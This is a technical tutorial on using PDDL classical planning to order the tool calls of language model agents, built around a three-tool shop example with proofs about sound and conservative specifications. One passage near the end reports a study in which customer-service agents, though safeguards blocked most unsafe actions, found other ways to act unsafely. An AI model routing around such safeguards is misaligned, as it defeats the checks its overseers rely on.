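# Classical planning with PDDL for tool-using language model agents: feasible call sequences and the cost of specifying tools

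## How tools, plans and PDDL fit together

A language model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out requests. It uses tools to do anything beyond writing text. A tool is a function, usually a web API, that the agent can call with arguments and that returns a response or changes something outside the agent. For example, looking up a flight and booking it each take a tool call. Many requests need several calls, and the order often matters because one call supplies a value that another needs or changes something that another depends on.

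Classical planning is a branch of artificial intelligence that grew out of robotics in the late 1960s. A classical planner is a program that takes a starting situation, a goal and a formal description of every available action, then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. The standard notation for the input is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A developer who describes in PDDL what each tool requires and changes can use a planner to order the calls and the language model to work out what the user wants.

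### What a schema contains

A language model cannot run a tool itself, so it usually works in a loop with the developer's code, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes. The developer sends the model the user's message and a tool catalog, which lists the tools with their descriptions and schemas. The model replies with a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments. The developer's code runs the tool and returns the response to the model, which then requests another call or writes its final answer. The developer defines the available operations and the shape of their inputs and outputs, and the model chooses which operations to call and when.

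A schema is the machine-readable list of a tool's parameters and their types, and sometimes of the fields it returns. In OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, a tool definition has a name, a prose description, a schema for the parameters and a switch for "strict mode", which forces the model's arguments to fit the schema. If a parameter is an order number typed as a string, strict mode ensures that the model supplies a string, but a model that has no order number can still invent one. Anthropic cautions developers that its small Haiku models "may infer missing parameters".

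So a schema describes how to call a tool, but not when. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which services offer tools to agents, has the same limit. In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a tool definition consists of a name, a description, an input schema and a few optional fields, such as an output schema and "annotations". It has no field for preconditions or effects. The annotations come closest, with four yes/no hints about behavior that a blog post by Model Context Protocol (2026) lists: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. Agents must treat the hints as untrusted unless they trust the server. Even a truthful "destructive" hint doesn't specify what the call destroys, which a planner would need to know.

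The conditions therefore end up in the prose description, if anywhere. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) points out that the model chooses its calls using only each tool's description, name and schema, because it cannot inspect the tool's code. The MCP standard also relies on prose. In its shopping basket example, `create_basket` returns an identifier that the model must pass to `add_item`. If baskets expire after a day, the standard advises saying so in the description of `create_basket`.

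Many tool descriptions seem to have too little detail for that job. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) covers 1,856 MCP tools, and about 65% of them have a description that gives only the tool's basic function. Descriptions of individual parameters were more detailed, with about 77% reaching the next level, which includes more operational constraints. For that reason, and because the study was about security, the 65% figure is only a rough guide to how many tools have an unwritten precondition.

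### A shop with three tools

For example, an online shop's agent might have three tools. `find_order` requires a customer's email address and returns an order number. `apply_voucher` and `dispatch_order` both require that order number, and both work only while the order is pending. After `dispatch_order` runs, the order is no longer pending. A customer provides an email address and asks the agent to apply a voucher and dispatch the order, which is still pending.

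The calls work in only one sequence: find the order, apply the voucher, then dispatch the order. If the agent dispatches first, the voucher call fails, and the shop has no tool that makes a dispatched order pending again. The three schemas don't specify this sequence. `apply_voucher` and `dispatch_order` both take an order number, and their schemas allow either to run first.

Most agents today decide the order of tool calls in one of two ways. Some choose one call at a time and reason briefly between calls, a pattern that ReAct (2023) made popular. Others, such as HuggingGPT, ReWOO and LLMCompiler, have the model write a list of subtasks or a dependency graph before anything runs. In both designs, the same language model interprets the request and constructs the plan. As Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) observe in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, this means nothing guarantees that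 a call's inputs will be available and its other conditions met when it runs.

The two designs fail in different ways. An agent that picks one call at a time can react to errors, and MCP tools return error messages partly so that models can correct themselves and retry. Retrying can fix a date in the wrong format, but it doesn't help once the parcel has left. A plan that the model writes in advance can be checked before the first call, but it can read well and still have its steps in the wrong order. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a plan that fetches data before authenticating the user.

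A strong model will very likely call three tools in the right sequence, especially if the description of `apply_voucher` mentions pending orders. OpenAI recommends using the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) to describe when and when not to use each function, and merging functions that always run one after the other. The shop could hardly merge `apply_voucher` into `dispatch_order`, since many orders go out without a voucher. Instructions in prose make a correct sequence more likely, but checking the sequence requires conditions in a form that a program can compute with.

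### States, actions and plans as sets

Classical planning gets by with very little mathematics. Everything in it is a set of facts.

A *state* is the set of facts that the planner records as true at one moment. The shop needs only five facts: *email* (the agent has the customer's email address), *number* (the agent has the order number), *pending*, *voucher* (the voucher is on the order) and *dispatched*. Any fact not in the state counts as false. The starting state is {email, pending}. The *goal* is also a set of facts, here {voucher, dispatched}, and any state that contains both satisfies it, whatever else the state contains.

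A planner represents a tool as an *action*. The action's *preconditions* are the facts that must hold before the call, and its *effects* are the changes the call makes. An *add effect* makes a fact true, and a *delete effect* makes one false.

| Action | Preconditions | Add effects | Delete effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find_order` | email | number | none |
| `apply_voucher` | number, pending | voucher | none |
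| `dispatch_order` | number, pending | dispatched | pending |

The fact *number* means only that the agent has some order number. The actual value is unknown until `find_order` returns, but the planner doesn't need it.

When an action runs, the state changes by a fixed rule:

new state = (state minus delete effects) plus add effects

Facts that the action neither adds nor deletes stay as they were. For PDDL, Shrestha and colleagues define the result of applying action a in state s as γ(s, a) = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a), which applies deletions before additions. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) applies additions first. The two versions differ only when an action deletes and adds the same fact, which remains in the state under the PDDL rule but is removed under the other.

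A *plan* is a sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ. Starting from the state s₀, the rule gives the next state after each action, sᵢ = γ(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ). The plan is *feasible* if the state before each action contains all of that action's preconditions, pre(aᵢ) ⊆ sᵢ₋₁, and the last state contains the goal, G ⊆ sₙ.

In the shop, `find_order` turns {email, pending} into {email, pending, number}. This satisfies both preconditions of `apply_voucher`, which adds *voucher*. Then `dispatch_order` removes *pending* and adds *dispatched*, which leaves {email, number, voucher, dispatched}. This state contains the goal, so the plan is feasible. If the last two calls are swapped, the state after dispatch is {email, number, dispatched}. `apply_voucher` then fails the precondition check because *pending* is missing, so the check catches the error before any tool runs.

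Classical planning relies on several assumptions, which Aiello and Georgievski list. The number of states is finite, the starting state is complete and fully observable, every action has one fixed result, only actions change the state, and time is not represented explicitly. For the shop, this means that `find_order` never fails, the customer does not cancel halfway through, and the order really is pending at the start. Web services often break these assumptions, and much of the work on planners for tools deals with such cases.

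### Domain file, problem file and planner

PDDL splits the description into two files. The *domain file* holds what stays the same across requests: the types of object, the predicates (templates for facts, such as "order x is pending") and the actions. The *problem file* holds the objects, the starting state and the goal of one request. The shop would need one domain file for its three tools. If the next customer only wants an order sent out, the shop can reuse that file with a new problem file whose goal is just {dispatched}.

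The planner reads both files and needs no shop-specific code. A common choice is Fast Downward, a general-purpose planner. *LLM+Reasoning+Planning for Supporting Incomplete User Queries in Presence of APIs* (Agarwal, Sreepathy and colleagues, 2024) used it with a one-second search limit for an assistant at the software company Intuit.

The simplest method is forward search. The planner begins at the starting state, lists the actions whose preconditions hold there, computes the state each would lead to, and repeats this from the new states until one of them contains the goal. The shop has only five reachable states, including the dead end after an early dispatch, so a planner can search them all quickly. Real catalogs grow quickly once actions have parameters. Aiello and Georgievski count 45 million versions of a single "load" action for 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, most of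 which are irrelevant to any given goal. A planner can instead search backward from the goal, considering only actions that contribute to it, but it must then handle whole sets of states at a time. Forward search became practical through heuristics, estimates of how far a state is from the goal, which planners now derive automatically from the action descriptions. According to Hoffmann, Bertoli and colleagues (2009), in *Message-Based Web Service Composition, Integrity Constraints, and Planning under Uncertainty*, such techniques have made planners several orders of magnitude more scalable since the mid-1990s. Even so, deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, a class of problems for which nobody has a fast general method. Much of this difficulty comes from delete effects, which make facts false. If no action had them, and preconditions only required facts to be true, a planner could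 easily decide whether a plan exists by applying every available action until no new facts appeared.

### From STRIPS to web services

Preconditions, add lists and delete lists come from STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed at the Stanford Research Institute in 1971. It planned the actions of Shakey, a robot that could move between locations, block and unblock doors, and push objects. The original STRIPS language used first-order logic, and the meaning of its action descriptions proved hard to define precisely. The plain sets of facts are a later simplification. Older texts call actions "operators". In 1998 Drew McDermott and colleagues created PDDL, mainly so that the planners in an international competition could all run on the same problems.

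The vocabulary reached software services in the 2000s. Martin, Burstein and colleagues (2004) proposed *OWL-S*, a language for describing web services so that programs could find, call and combine them without a human reading the documentation. McDermott co-wrote the proposal, and the language lets developers write conditions in PDDL. OWL-S describes a service by its inputs, outputs, preconditions and effects (IOPEs). Inputs and outputs are information exchanged between the customer and the service, while preconditions and effects concern the state of the world. When a bookshop sells a book, the inputs are a credit card number and expiration date, and the output is a receipt. The precondition is that the card exists and is not overdrawn, and the effect is that the book changes owner and travels from the warehouse to the buyer.

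By that division, the order number in the three-tool shop is information, and *pending* is part of the world. A planner needs both in its state, so the shop has a fact for "the agent has the order number". OWL-S has a similar, earlier example, a sample precondition that an agent must know a credit card's number to send it.

Web services at the time were usually described in WSDL, which had the same gap that tool schemas have now. W3C (2005), the web's standards body, noted in a comment on WSDL-S, a proposal to extend the format, that WSDL 2.0 covered inputs and outputs but not preconditions or effects. According to the proposal, which W3C also published, a WSDL description did not reveal "what changes to the environment the service makes". A service described by its inputs, outputs, preconditions and effects looks much like a planning action, so Hoffmann and colleagues treat linking services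 together as a planning problem. Two decades after OWL-S, *Contract2Tool* (2026) applies the same idea to the tools of language model agents and calls the descriptions "contracts". It also points out that work on such contracts usually assumes somebody has already written them.

A written description can also be wrong. OWL-S gives each service a short profile for advertising it and a detailed process model for using it, and allows the two to contradict each other. Martin and colleagues give the example of a service with the profile of a travel agent and the process model of a bookseller, which customers would choose to book a trip but which would require an ISBN.

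## What the planner guarantees and when the guarantee fails

A planner guarantees only that, if the specification describes the tools correctly and the starting state is right, every call in the plan will succeed and the goal will hold after the last one. A short proof shows where each assumption about the tools matters.

Take a feasible plan a₁, …, aₙ and the states s₀, …, sₙ that the planner computed for it. We show by induction that after i calls, the facts tracked by the planner that really hold are exactly those in sᵢ. For i = 0, this means that the starting state is right. Suppose the claim is true after i − 1 calls. Because the plan is feasible, sᵢ₋₁ contains every precondition of aᵢ, so those preconditions really hold and the tool accepts the call. The tool makes the changes in its specification and no others, so the tracked facts that hold afterwards are γ(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ), which is sᵢ.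 The claim is therefore true for every i up to n, and since sₙ contains the goal, the goal really holds after the last call.

### Six orders of three calls

The shop's three calls can run in six orders. Starting from {email, pending}, with the goal {voucher, dispatched}, only one of them is feasible.

| Order | States after the start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| find, apply, dispatch | {email, pending, number}, then {email, pending, number, voucher}, then {email, number, voucher, dispatched} | goal reached |
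| find, dispatch, apply | {email, pending, number}, then {email, number, dispatched} | `apply_voucher` lacks *pending* |
| apply, find, dispatch | none | `apply_voucher` lacks *number* |
| apply, dispatch, find | none | `apply_voucher` lacks *number* |
| dispatch, find, apply | none | `dispatch_order` lacks *number* |
| dispatch, apply, find | none | `dispatch_order` lacks *number* |

Four call sequences fail at the first call because the agent has no order number yet. A program that checks only inputs and outputs would also reject those four. The planner can reject "find, dispatch, apply" only if the tool specification also includes the fact that `dispatch_order` deletes *pending*.

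Suppose the developer forgets that delete effect. The planner then computes the state after dispatch as {email, pending, number, dispatched}, so `apply_voucher` passes its check and the last state contains the goal. Two plans of three calls each now appear valid, and the planner may return either. If it returns the wrong one, the shop sends the parcel and then refuses the voucher. The planner has worked correctly, but the tool made a change that its specification didn't list, so the proof no longer applies.

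### Soundness, completeness and optimality

A planner's "guarantee" may refer to any of three properties, all relative to the specification. A planner is *sound* if every plan it returns is feasible. It is *complete* if it finds a plan whenever one exists, given enough time and memory. It is *optimal* if the plan it returns has the fewest calls or the lowest total cost.

Forward search is sound even with a bad heuristic. It extends a sequence only with actions whose preconditions hold, so any sequence it returns is feasible. Whether it is also complete and optimal depends on which states it skips and the order in which it visits the rest.

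| Search method | Finds a plan if one exists? | Quality of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first | yes | fewest calls |
| A* with a heuristic that never overestimates | yes | lowest cost |
| Greedy best-first, remembering visited states | yes, if the heuristic never wrongly rules out a state | no promise |
| Enforced hill-climbing | no | no promise |

Breadth-first search checks every state one call away, then every state two calls away, and so on, so the first plan it finds is a shortest one. Shrestha and colleagues use it in their agent. A* ranks states by the cost so far plus the estimated cost of reaching the goal. Both breadth-first search and A* can need memory that grows exponentially with the length of the plan, according to the textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents*. Greedy best-first search continues from the state with the lowest estimated distance to the goal. It is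 often much faster, but it can loop unless it records the states it has visited.

Enforced hill-climbing looks for any state that seems closer to the goal than the current one, moves there and never goes back. In the shop, this can fail even with a perfect specification. Suppose the heuristic counts the goal facts still missing, which is two at the start. After `find_order`, applying the voucher and dispatching the order each reduce the count to one. If the search picks dispatch, it is stuck because it can no longer apply the voucher.

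*The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2006) introduced Fast Downward, a planner based on heuristic search that offers many of these methods. Which guarantees hold therefore depends on the planner's settings, and small differences can matter. The developers list several examples in *Analyse whether a configuration guarantees completeness* (gabi, 2026), an issue on the planner's tracker. A search is incomplete if it considers only the heuristic's preferred actions, or if it relies on a heuristic that can wrongly mark a state as a dead end. It can lose optimality if it doesn't revisit a state after finding a lower-cost path to it.

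For most tool-using agents, soundness matters more than optimality, because one unnecessary lookup adds only a fraction of a second. Completeness matters when the planner returns no plan.

### "No plan exists" and "no plan found"

Suppose a customer asks for a voucher on an order that has already gone out. The starting state is {email, dispatched} and the goal is {voucher}. The planner can call `find_order`, which leads to {email, number, dispatched}, and no call changes that state. The planner has now searched every reachable state and none contains *voucher*, so no plan exists and the agent can tell the customer so. If the planner had run out of time after the first state, it could not have ruled out a plan.

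Shrestha and colleagues distinguish the two answers. Their search returns NOPLAN if it has expanded every reachable state, and LIMIT if it has expanded 2,048 states first. They did not measure how often it returns NOPLAN, the more useful answer, rather than LIMIT. If Intuit's assistant reaches its one-second search limit without finding a plan, the search has only timed out, and a plan may still exist.

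Planners have not always made this clear. In *Newbe question about searches* (Trappmann, 2021), a Fast Downward user described running a bundle of searches on a problem with known solutions of fewer than 80 steps, where the best plan found had 112. Several searches ended with a message that they had completely explored the state space and found no solution, although later ones did find plans. The developers acknowledged in the 2026 discussion that this message is wrong for incomplete settings, because such a search may not have explored the whole state space.

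Exit codes are more reliable than the message. Fast Downward's *Exit Codes* lists 11 for a provably unsolvable task, 12 for a search that ended without a solution, and 22 and 23 for running out of memory and time. In 2026 the developers added code 13, for "unsolvable within the bound", and made the planner report proven unsolvability in more cases. A search with a cost bound gets code 13 even if the bound never ruled anything out. In *report unsolvability for bounded search algos if the bound was not used*, simon (2026) proposed changing this. An agent's developer should probably treat only code 11 as grounds for telling a user that something is impossible, and only as far as the specification can be trusted.

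### Checking a plan with a separate program

Planners are large programs and have bugs, but checking a finished plan is much simpler than finding one. A program called a validator checks the plan by replaying it from the starting state, which takes a number of steps roughly proportional to the plan's length.

The best-known validator is VAL. Howey and Long (2003) explain in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1* that it became possible once a planning competition had settled what PDDL 2.1 descriptions mean, and therefore which plans are valid. VAL can also be wrong. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) point out that performance optimizations in VAL's code obscure how it relates to the official meaning of PDDL, so they want a validator with a machine-checked proof of correctness.

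Validation doesn't depend on where a plan came from, so a system that uses a validator can be sound even if its source of plans is unreliable. In *GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes Python programs that produce plans, and a validator checks every plan before the program gets credit for it. Shrestha and colleagues also tested a version of their agent in which a language model writes the plan and ordinary code applies the same check that the planner's own plans satisfy. That version loses completeness, because the model's failure to produce a valid plan doesn't show whether one exists.

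A claim that no plan exists is harder to check than a plan, because there is no sequence to replay. One kind of evidence is a set of states that includes the start state but no goal state, and that no action leads out of. The two states in the late-voucher example form such a set. Eriksson (2019) developed certificates of this kind, along with a proof system for the same purpose, and showed that every unsolvable planning task has such a certificate. Under certain conditions, an independent program can check a certificate efficiently relative to its size, but the certificate may be large.

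None of this catches the forgotten delete effect. VAL reads the same domain file as the planner and would approve "find, dispatch, apply" too.

### How hard the search can get

With n facts there are up to 2ⁿ states. The shop's five facts allow 32 states, while 30 facts allow about a billion. Plans can also be extremely long. If the facts are the digits of a binary counter and each action is one way of adding 1, the shortest plan from all zeros to all ones has 2ⁿ − 1 steps.

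Deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether there is a plan of at most k steps. The memory needed grows only polynomially with the size of the description, even if the running time grows much faster. Aiello and Georgievski point out that the problem is still NP-hard without delete effects if preconditions can require facts to be false. It gets harder if the notation allows functions that create new objects without end, because a planner may then never stop on a problem that has no plan.

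These results concern the worst case. Requests to a tool-using agent rarely resemble binary counters, and most need only a handful of calls. Difficulty is more likely when the catalog is large and the request is impossible, because the planner must then search every reachable state before it can report that no plan exists.

### Specifications that are wrong in a safe direction

The induction proof relies on an exact specification, which is hard to write from a web API's documentation. Some errors are harmless, provided that no precondition or goal requires a fact to be false.

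For each tool call a, pre(a), add(a) and del(a) are the preconditions, add effects and delete effects listed in the specification, and pre′(a), add′(a) and del′(a) are those of the real tool. The states s₀, s₁, … are those the specification predicts, and r₀, r₁, … are the real ones.

| | Conservative specification | Permissive specification |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | pre ⊇ pre′ | pre ⊆ pre′ |
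| Add effects | add ⊆ add′ | add ⊇ add′ |
| Delete effects | del ⊇ del′ | del ⊆ del′ |
| Starting state | s₀ ⊆ r₀ | s₀ ⊇ r₀ |
| Answer to trust | a plan | "no plan exists" |

**Lemma.** Every plan that is feasible under a conservative specification also runs in reality and reaches the goal.

*Proof.* The aim is to show that sᵢ ⊆ rᵢ after every call, meaning that every fact the planner believes is true. This holds at the start by assumption. Suppose sᵢ₋₁ ⊆ rᵢ₋₁. Then pre′(aᵢ) ⊆ pre(aᵢ) ⊆ sᵢ₋₁ ⊆ rᵢ₋₁, so the real tool accepts the call. Now take any fact in sᵢ. If the specification says that aᵢ added it, the real tool added it too, since add ⊆ add′. Otherwise the fact was already in sᵢ₋₁ and is not in del(aᵢ). It was therefore in rᵢ₋₁, and the real tool didn't delete it, since del′ ⊆ del. Either way the fact is in rᵢ. At the end, G ⊆ sₙ ⊆ rₙ. ∎

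For a permissive specification, the same argument applies in the opposite direction. For any sequence of calls that works in reality, rᵢ ⊆ sᵢ at every step, so each precondition in the specification holds, and so does the goal. Every real plan is therefore also a plan under the specification, and if a complete search finds no plan under the specification, no real plan exists.

In the shop example, leaving out the delete effect of `dispatch_order` makes the specification permissive. Its plans may fail, as "find, dispatch, apply" did, but the planner still correctly finds no plan for applying a voucher to an order already sent out. Suppose a cautious developer restores that effect but also lists *pending* as a delete effect of applying a voucher, wrongly suspecting that this takes the order out of that state. The specification is now conservative. It never produces a plan that fails, but it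 produces no plan for the original request, even though one exists.

A single specification can be trusted both when it yields a plan and when it yields none only if it satisfies both columns, which means every inclusion must be an equality. An alternative is to keep two specifications, one conservative and one permissive. If the conservative one yields a plan, the agent runs it. If a complete search with the permissive one finds no plan, the agent declines the task. Otherwise, the agent doesn't know whether the task is feasible and could ask a person.

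The restriction to positive conditions matters because omitting an add effect, which is normally conservative, can make the planner accept an infeasible call when a condition is negative. Suppose the shop adds a `change_address` tool that requires *dispatched* to be false, and the specification of `dispatch_order` omits the add effect *dispatched*. The planner would then allow an address change after dispatch. A developer can avoid the problem by writing the negative condition as a positive fact, such as *not yet dispatched*, and applying the same inclusions to it.

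Specifications for tool catalogs often allow calls that the tools would refuse or rule out calls that they would accept. On a benchmark of retail tasks, Shrestha and colleagues gave their planner no business rules, so the planning model lacked the tools' rule that an agent may cancel only pending orders. A plan to cancel a shipped order could be valid in the model, but the tool would refuse it. Their "no plan" answer, NOPLAN, has a different basis from the lemma. When the code that runs the plan decides which calls may run, it ignores any output that a tool's entry doesn't declare. NOPLAN therefore proves that no sequence the agent would permit can complete the request, though a sequence of calls to the real tools might have completed it.

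### Where the idea comes from

Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, develop a conservative method for an agent that must avoid even one failed action and has only records of past successful plans. They give each action the most preconditions and the fewest effects that the records allow, and prove that every plan from the resulting model works in reality. They also note that the planner may find no plan even when one exists; with no records, the model contains no actions.

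Their definition of a *safe* model is stricter than the lemma. Whenever the model allows an action, the action must really be able to run and must lead to exactly the state the model predicts. If `dispatch_order` also sends the customer an email and the specification doesn't mention it, that violates their definition but is harmless under the lemma. The stricter definition lets their guarantee cover conditions that require something to be false. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) extends the approach to actions with parameters and shows that the original method yields the least restrictive model that the records can prove safe. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) extends the definition to actions involving quantities, where it applies only if learning introduces no numerical errors.

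Aineto and Scala (2024) cover both directions in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*. They compare models by their transitions, the triples of a state, an action and the next state. A model is sound if all its transitions are real, so all its plans work, and complete if it includes every real transition, so it allows every plan that works. Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A model in which every action requires each fact to be both true and false is sound because no action can ever run. They also found that the tightest complete model generally can't be written as a classical specification, because it may need alternative sets of preconditions and several possible results for one action. Given enough examples, the sound and complete models converge on the true one.

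Garland and Lesh (2002), in *Plan Evaluation with Incomplete Action Descriptions*, consider developers who know roughly where their descriptions are incomplete. An expert can declare, for instance, that an action has no unlisted preconditions or never makes a particular fact false. Their algorithm then checks a plan in one pass and lists the remaining risks, such as an unlisted delete effect that would remove a fact a later action needs. They prove, again by induction, that a plan without risks cannot fail if everything in the descriptions is correct. Order alone can change the number of risks; in one of their examples, two actions carry three in one order and four in the other.

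Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011) quantify this in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*. If a developer marks K preconditions and effects as possible, there are 2ᴷ candidate specifications. The *robustness* of a plan is the total probability of the candidates in which it works. In the shop, the developer might mark the deletion of *pending* by `dispatch_order` as possible, with probability ½. "Find, apply, dispatch" works in both candidates and has robustness 1. "Find, dispatch, apply" works only if the deletion doesn't happen and has robustness ½. A planner that maximizes robustness would pick the right order even if no one determined whether `dispatch_order` deletes *pending*.

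The number of candidates in which a plan succeeds depends on what happens after a refused call. Nguyen and colleagues let the plan continue from the unchanged state. In their main example, which has three uncertain features, the plan succeeds in six of eight candidates. It would succeed in only four if the agent stopped at the first refusal.

### What real tools do to the assumptions

A conservative specification protects against some mistakes in describing the tools. It doesn't help when a tool or its environment violates the assumptions of classical planning. Web services regularly violate three of these assumptions.

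- **Fixed results.** `find_order` may time out, or find no order under that email address. The specification promises *number*, and sometimes the call doesn't deliver it. A strictly conservative specification would have to drop the promise, and then the planner could never use the tool.
- **Full knowledge at the start.** The lemma allows the planner to be ignorant of true facts but not to believe false ones. An agent that assumes the order is pending without checking may have a false starting state, while one that leaves *pending* out can't plan to dispatch anything. It needs some way to plan a lookup whose answer it doesn't know yet.
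- **No outside change.** A warehouse worker may dispatch the order between two of the agent's calls. Both proofs assume that the real state changes only when the agent calls a tool, so a correct specification and a correct start aren't enough.

The planner therefore guarantees only that the plan works if every call returns what it should and nobody else interferes. This still helps when a call fails, because if the specification is right, the developer can rule out a bad ordering and look for an outage or a change made by someone else. The agent has to check each result as it comes in and be ready to plan again.

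### Feasible plans that nobody wants

Even when every assumption holds, a feasible plan can be a bad idea. Suppose an order is on hold because the customer owes money, and the shop has a `waive_balance` tool that cancels the debt and makes the order pending. The customer asks for the order to be dispatched. The planner returns "find the order, waive the balance, dispatch", which is feasible and may well be the shortest plan. The goal includes only *dispatched*, so the planner is free to change any other fact, including the debt.

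The developer can prevent this by giving `waive_balance` a precondition, such as *manager approval*, that no tool in the catalog can add. Giving the action a high cost is a weaker remedy, because an optimal planner will still use it when no lower-cost plan exists. Either way, someone has to anticipate the problem and write it down.

Some requirements also apply to the whole plan, while a classical goal describes only its end. Dantas and colleagues define safety as a property of the entire sequence of actions. Preconditions can express a simple ordering rule, such as authenticating before fetching data, but blocking bad calls one at a time may not be enough. Their survey describes a study of customer-service agents in which safeguards stopped 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other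 ways to do something unsafe. This is a single study, and its agents didn't use a classical planner.

A plan can also satisfy every condition the planner represents and still act on the wrong object. The fact *number* doesn't record whose order it is. If the language model misreads the request or picks another customer's order, the calls will run in a valid sequence and send out the wrong parcel. Shrestha and colleagues have a language model check whether each result matches the request, but only after the call has run, when the parcel may already have left.

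## Writing a tool as a PDDL action

So far the shop's facts have had no arguments, because there was only one order. Facts in PDDL usually name the objects they concern, so the same three actions can serve every customer and every order. This is the shop's domain file:

```
(define (domain shop)
  (:requirements :strips :typing)
  (:types customer order)
  (:predicates
    (has-email ?c - customer)
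    (placed-by ?o - order ?c - customer)
    (has-number ?o - order)
    (pending ?o - order)
    (voucher-applied ?o - order)
    (dispatched ?o - order))

  (:action find_order
    :parameters (?c - customer ?o - order)
    :precondition (and (has-email ?c) (placed-by ?o ?c))
    :effect (has-number ?o))

  (:action apply_voucher
    :parameters (?o - order)
    :precondition (and (has-number ?o) (pending ?o))
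    :effect (voucher-applied ?o))

  (:action dispatch_order
    :parameters (?o - order)
    :precondition (and (has-number ?o) (pending ?o))
    :effect (and (dispatched ?o) (not (pending ?o)))))
```

The first line names the domain. `:requirements` lists the language features in use, here basic actions (`:strips`) and types (`:typing`). `:types` declares two kinds of object. Each line under `:predicates` is a template for facts. Names that start with a question mark are variables, so `(pending ?o - order)` means that some order `?o` is pending.

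In each action, `:parameters` lists the variables, `:precondition` lists the facts that must hold, and `:effect` lists the changes. The word `and` joins several facts. An effect inside `not` is a delete effect, and every other effect here is an add effect.

Five of the predicates correspond to the five facts used so far. The sixth, `placed-by`, is needed once there are several customers. Without it, the planner could use one customer's email address to find another customer's order. No action changes `placed-by`.

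The problem file describes one request:

```
(define (problem voucher-then-dispatch)
  (:domain shop)
  (:objects ana - customer  order1 - order)
  (:init (has-email ana) (placed-by order1 ana) (pending order1))
  (:goal (and (voucher-applied order1) (dispatched order1))))
```

`:domain` refers to the domain file by name, and `:objects` lists the things involved. `order1` is a placeholder, since the agent doesn't have the real order number yet. `:init` is the starting state, and `:goal` lists the facts that must hold at the end.

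From these files a planner returns a plan with one action per line:

```
(find_order ana order1)
(apply_voucher order1)
(dispatch_order order1)
```

The agent's code turns each line into a tool call and replaces `order1` with the number that `find_order` returned.

### Choosing facts, names and types

A developer starts by deciding which facts to track. A fact is worth tracking if some tool requires it or some user might ask for it. For example, `dispatch_order` may email the customer and lower the stock count, but the file can leave out both effects because no tool in the shop depends on them and customers don't request them. To find the facts worth tracking, the developer can write a few dozen likely requests as goals, then list the conditions under which each tool will not run.

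The next step is to choose one vocabulary for the whole catalog. A planner links two tools only if an effect of one is identical to a precondition of the other. In the agent that Shrestha and colleagues built, a tool that returns `lat` doesn't supply a tool that needs `latitude` unless a mapping table equates the two names. If a tool has no return schema, their program can infer the output from the tool's name, such as a field called "order" for `find_order`. Under that rule alone, `apply_voucher` would still have no source for the order number it needs.

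The opposite error is giving two things the same name. Many APIs call every identifier `id`. If a customer lookup returns `id` and `dispatch_order` requires `id`, a specification that copies these names will let the planner pass a customer's ID to the dispatch tool. Renaming each field after the thing it identifies is safer.

Types stop the planner from considering nonsensical actions, such as dispatching a customer. They also shrink the search. With 100 customers and 100 orders, there are 10,000 ways to fill in the parameters of `find_order` if they have types and 40,000 if they don't.

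A parser can also catch a misspelled PDDL type before any planning starts. Agarwal and colleagues instead write types as ordinary facts, such as `(has_type ?out invoice_sales_report)`, which is flexible but makes spelling mistakes harder to notice. Their printed domain file has `invoice_sales_report`, while the rules that interpret users' requests have `invoices_sales_report`. With this mismatch, a request for the report could never satisfy the action's precondition. Presumably the code they ran was different, since their system handled more than 90% of such requests correctly.

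### Turning inputs and documentation into preconditions

Each required input in the schema becomes a precondition that the agent has a value for it. Optional inputs don't. Shrestha and colleagues automate this step, and their rule shows how much of an action a schema can supply. For a tool c with required inputs In(c) and possible outputs Out(c), they set

pre(c) = Available(In(c)) ∪ K_pre

add(c) = Available(Out(c)) ∪ K_add

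del(c) = K_del

where the K terms are facts that a developer adds by hand. No part of the delete effects comes from the schema. A specification generated only from schemas therefore has no delete effects at all, and would allow the shop to dispatch an order before applying the voucher.

Some tools accept alternative inputs. If `find_order` takes either an email address or a phone number, the developer can write a precondition with `or`, or write two actions, `find_order_by_email` and `find_order_by_phone`. Two actions are usually better, because the plan then shows which input to send and more planners can read the file.

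The developer then adds the conditions that only the documentation mentions, such as *pending*. Error messages are another good source, since each one describes a case in which the tool does not run. Shrestha and colleagues wrote such rules by hand for only one of their four benchmarks, ToolSandbox, which simulates device settings. In ToolSandbox, sending a message requires cellular service, and switching on cellular service requires the agent to deal with low-battery mode first.

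Some tools work only while a fact is false, such as an address change that must happen before dispatch. PDDL can express this with the precondition `(not (dispatched ?o))` if the file declares `:negative-preconditions`. To keep the lemma on conservative specifications valid, the developer instead uses an opposite fact, such as `(not-dispatched ?o)`. Every action that changes one of the two facts must then also change the other, and the starting state must include whichever one is true.

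### Listing the effects

Add effects come from the fields a tool returns and the changes it makes. Shrestha and colleagues count optional return fields as outputs, so a plan may rely on a field that the response turns out not to contain. A cautious developer would leave optional fields out, though the planner would then sometimes fail to find a plan that would have worked.

Delete effects are easier to forget, because documentation describes what a tool achieves more often than what it makes false. The developer can check for them using a grid with a row for each action and a column for each predicate, asking for each cell whether the call can make that fact false. The shop's grid has 18 cells. Most answers are obviously no, but the developer has to consider whether `dispatch_order` can make *pending* false.

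**One action per tool or one per setting value.** Suppose the shop adds a tool `set_hold` with an on/off argument. Switching the hold on means the order is no longer pending, and switching it off makes the order pending again. A single action can't have both results, so the developer writes two:

```
(:action set_hold_on
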